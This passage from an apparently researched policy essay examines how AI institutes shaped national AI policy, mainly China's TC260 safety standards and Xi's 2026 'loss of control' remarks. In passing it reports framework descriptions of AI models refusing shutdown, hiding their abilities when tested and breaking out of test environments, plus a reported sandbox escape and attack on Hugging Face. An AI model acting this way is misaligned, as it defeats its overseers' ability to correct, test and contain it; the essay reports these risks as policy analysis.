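The rival view is that the state puts application first and treats general AI as a distant possibility. Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 support it, because their official headline, as translated by Interpret: China, stresses an application-oriented approach. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan says he thinks Beijing handles a new technology in three phases, first controlling political speech, then spreading the technology through the economy, and then tackling the side effects. On this account, AI+ belongs to the second phase, as "Internet Plus" did a decade earlier.

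Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, have discussed AGI publicly, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. But Graylin found in July 2026 that Chinese laboratories generally define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

If general AI were the leadership's supreme technological goal, it would probably have a national programme with its own budget and deadline, and no such programme is known. One could exist in secret, as China's nuclear programme did, but half a sentence in a five-year plan is weak evidence that general AI is the supreme goal. The application-first view fits the national documents better, and the Jamestown Foundation's view fits Beijing's city government.

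Zhu had little influence on national policy under either view. If the foundation is right, the leadership had wanted general AI since 2017, so he was telling it what it already believed. If the rival view is right, he asked for a national mission and did not get one.

### Zhou Bowen and the standards committee

Zhou Bowen is better placed to influence policy. TC260 drafts China's cybersecurity standards, including those for AI, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a working group on AI safety chaired by Zhou, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported. His four deputies come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, the industry ministry's research academy, a police ministry research institute and a state centre that evaluates IT security.

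At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for 2026, which include grading AI applications by risk, chatbots that imitate people, agent safety, guardrails and data protection. Most are ordinary regulatory concerns, and only the work on agents is close to the severe risks that Zhou's laboratory studies.

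TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much closer to the institutes' positions. The committee calls for research into agreed rules on catastrophic risks and makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles. It describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities when they notice a test, or break out of a test environment and into outside systems. It also warns in the preface that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

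The framework came out on 14 September, six months after Zhou's appointment, so he could have influenced it, but the dates also allow for several other causes. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0, six months before the appointment. In February 2026 the industry ministry's academy added deception and loss of control to its safety tests.

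An obvious source of the new framework's attention to agents is OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread so quickly in China early in 2026 that several government agencies issued warnings about it. The passage on breaking out of a test environment resembles an incident described by Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face shortly after the Shanghai conference in July. TC260 attributes its examples to industry reports, and its members could have learned all this from the news.

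TC260's wording does not suggest influence from the Shanghai laboratory either. TC260 sorts all AI risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in use and secondary effects on society, whereas the laboratory sorts severe risks by the source of the threat. TC260 also grades risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. These criteria only partly match the laboratory's three-part analysis.

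Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of the framework, names two bodies that helped to prepare it, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's own data and technology centre. It also mentions other research institutes and companies without naming them, and Zhou's laboratory may well be among them.

There is little evidence that Zhou changed version 3.0. He has a better chance of influencing the detailed standards that follow it. One of TC260's priorities is a way to assess the "maturity" of safety work, meaning how systematic an organisation's routines are rather than how its models score. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that Xu Jia, a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory, presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model to a workshop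 in July. If a future standard adopts the laboratory's levels, that will be good evidence of influence, though someone would still have to establish who invented them, because Tsinghua University also works on maturity models.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework isn't law, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said on state television that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces the interview. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) judged that academic debates had limited influence on policymaking, while the regulator maintained its influence through the standards committee TC260. A seat on that committee therefore probably gives an institute more influence than another paper on AI governance.

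It also creates a conflict of interest, since Zhou's laboratory releases models that these standards may cover. It does not make the laboratory a regulator, however. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's unreleased model, or that its test results automatically affect official approval.

### Where Xi's "loss of control" came from

Xi gave the keynote speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026. In DigiChina's collection of comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that it was the first time he was known to have mentioned loss of control over AI specifically. In January, he had raised the danger for future technologies in general.

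The order of dates does little to show which institute influenced Xi, because too many of them acted early enough. BAAI helped host the 2024 meeting on red lines, and the Shanghai laboratory published its risk framework in 2025. The founding document of China's safety association, also from 2025, called for early warning thresholds for AI that might threaten humanity. Any of these could have reached Xi's advisers, who could also have drawn on foreign newspapers.

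Xi's wording is more revealing because he used TC260's terms, "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生). According to Wen, version 1.0 of the framework, from 2024, concentrated on inherent risks and risks in use, and version 2.0 added secondary risks. Both terms were therefore in the framework ten months before the speech. This suggests that the phrase reached Xi through the regulator's committee rather than directly from a laboratory, although Xi and the committee may both have been using the common language of Chinese officials.

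Two months later, TC260 repeated some of the language in the preface to version 3.0, where it sets out to answer four "questions of the era" about AI. These are apparently the questions Xi had put to the conference. One of his was how people should get along with thinking machines.

The speech can also be explained without the institutes' influence. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argued in the DigiChina collection that Chinese leaders treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. With those models now near the frontier, the leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign audiences' worries. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, had already described Chinese policy as moving between control and growth depending on how the leadership rates the country's technology and economy.

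Sheehan gives the institutes a bit more credit. He told ChinaTalk that official thinking changed largely because the technology did, but also because groups inside China raised safety issues and won some attention from the leadership. He described Zhou's laboratory as one of the country's more safety-minded organisations. His account seems about right, since the institutes had concepts and tests ready when the leaders began to worry. Without them, the leaders' concerns might have been vaguer.

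But the meaning may have changed along the way. Arcesati doubted that Xi meant misaligned AI as safety researchers understand it, because an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had defined human control more broadly, to include human judgement and power. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information.

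Institute heads sometimes speak directly to the leadership. An outside expert usually leads the discussion at a Politburo study session, and Gao Wen, who heads Peng Cheng Laboratory, did so at the 2018 session on AI. But the leadership picks the subject and the speaker, so an invitation is better evidence of access than of influence.

### An association for talking to foreigners

The China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that counts as China's AI safety institute, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its founding members include BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Institute of Automation, Tsinghua and Peking universities, and two research bodies that serve the industry ministry.

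The institutes did not originate the idea of a national safety body. In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected a state institute that would test models. Instead, a coalition appeared seven months later, and in 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main planning agency, confirmed that the coalition had government backing.

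The institutes may have influenced the body's form without trying to. AI Frontiers attributes its loose structure to the government's wish to avoid choosing among rival institutions that all claimed expertise. If so, their competition helped produce a weaker body than any one of them would have designed for itself.

So far the association mainly represents China abroad. At its workshop during the 2026 Shanghai conference, more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants discussed tests and standards. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua said the main dangers were misuse, loss of control over long tasks and the erosion of people's thinking. Xue Lan, another of its leaders, has a direct route to policymakers as an adviser to the State Council, but he had it before the association existed.

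The institutes may also influence policy indirectly, through international meetings. Zhou, Yao and the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio all served, in a personal capacity, on the steering committee for Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026*. Sheehan found that Chinese regulators and scholars readily absorb ideas from foreign debates, so a point that Zhou helps to settle in Singapore could return to Beijing as international opinion. No Chinese policy is yet known to have come about this way.

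### The European campaign

European researchers have a stronger claim to have changed public policy. CAIRNE, the confederation of AI laboratories, began in 2018 under the name CLAIRE and asked from the start for a large shared centre modelled on CERN. The scientists behind ELLIS called for an intergovernmental laboratory that same year. In spring 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a distributed institute for AI in science. That July Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The pilot of RAISE, the Commission's network for AI in science, began in November 2025.

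The campaigners were years ahead of the Commission, which adopted their comparison with CERN. The Commission's "virtual institute" also closely resembles what its advisers had described. The advisers also pass the test of official credit, because their formal job is to advise the Commission. Europe would surely have spent money on AI without any of them, if only because the United States and China were doing so, but it probably would not have built a network for scientists and compared it to CERN.

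CAIRNE had much less success on substance. The RAISE pilot has about a thousandth of the public funding that CAIRNE wanted, and it has no central laboratory.

The advisers probably did better because the Commission could do what they asked with its existing research budget, whereas a central laboratory needs governments to find new money and agree on a site. The European Future AI Initiative, which seven countries and the Commission launched in December 2026, is closer to the original demand. Eight years of lobbying could explain the initiative, but fear of depending on American models could explain it just as well, and the governments have not said which mattered more.

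### Advice in the Gulf, Britain and Canada

The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI and published a national AI strategy in 2017, two years before it founded MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, and three years before it founded the Technology Innovation Institute. The institutes exist to carry out that strategy, but they may have influenced how much the state spends. Abu Dhabi pledged $300 million to support the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon models after the first ones did well. However, the pledge came from the institute's own parent council, so it is hard to tell whether the institute influenced the decision.

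In Saudi Arabia, the same government body makes AI policy and develops models. The Saudi Data and AI Authority drew up the national AI strategy in 2020 and later built the ALLaM models.

The clearest influence any Gulf institute has had on national policy is in Qatar. In 2019 researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute wrote a blueprint for a national AI strategy, and the ministry responsible for communications launched the strategy later that year. However, the strategy dealt with education, data, jobs and ethics, and the institute's Fanar language models came years later.

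The Alan Turing Institute's best example of policy influence is a guide to AI ethics and safety for public services, which the British government published in 2019. The institute's David Leslie wrote it, and the government credited the institute. Civil servants would have had a guide without him, but its content would have been different. When ministers wanted expertise on the most powerful AI models in 2023, they set up a new taskforce under the technology investor Ian Hogarth rather than turning to the institute. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

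In 2025 Canada's federal government appointed a task force to help write a new AI strategy. Members included Michael Bowling, a scientist at Amii in Edmonton, and Sam Ramadori, who helps run LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. The strategy, "AI for All", came out in June 2026 and centres on national sovereignty, economic opportunity and public trust, according to *Building Trust through Governance* (Coutinho and Potts, 2026).

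In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Owen (2026) explains that the government asked him to write on "Safe AI & Public Trust", so its use of the term "public trust" does not show that its advisers influenced it. The two sides also disagreed about the problem. Owen's report recommends policies to keep citizens safe, while Coutinho and Potts found that the government blamed low trust on people's poor knowledge of AI.

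### When the state influences the institute

Governments often choose the subjects on which experts advise them. China Daily's *CPPCC members discuss advancing 'AI Plus' initiative* (2026) reported that the conference to which Zhu had made his proposal met on 31 July 2026 to discuss how to deepen AI+. Wang Huning, one of the Party's top leaders, presided. Members could suggest better ways to spread AI through hospitals, for example, but they were discussing a policy the State Council had adopted a year earlier.

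Zhou's ideas show how closely an institute's thinking can follow official doctrine. He told The Paper in July 2026 that development and safety were like a mountain climb, in which each step up must rest on safe ground, rather than a tug-of-war. He praised the leadership for its long consistency in balancing development and security, and contrasted it with America's changes of course. His laboratory's AI-45° Law, under which safety and capability should grow at the same rate, closely matches that official slogan, which is several years older. Zhou may believe in the law for purely technical reasons, but a director with a different view of the right balance would have found it harder to get the chair at TC260.

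Governments steer these institutes more directly through funding than through doctrine. The British government moved the Turing towards defence by questioning its next grant, and Beijing gave BIGAI its task when it helped to found it. An institute can still choose its own direction, as BAAI did when it left language models to industry and turned to models of the physical world. Chinese planners have since come to favour physical AI too. In April 2025, Shanghai's city government listed embodied and spatial intelligence among its priorities for general AI. BAAI launched its WuJie series two months later, but it had been working on Emu, the model family that led to WuJie, since before the list came out.
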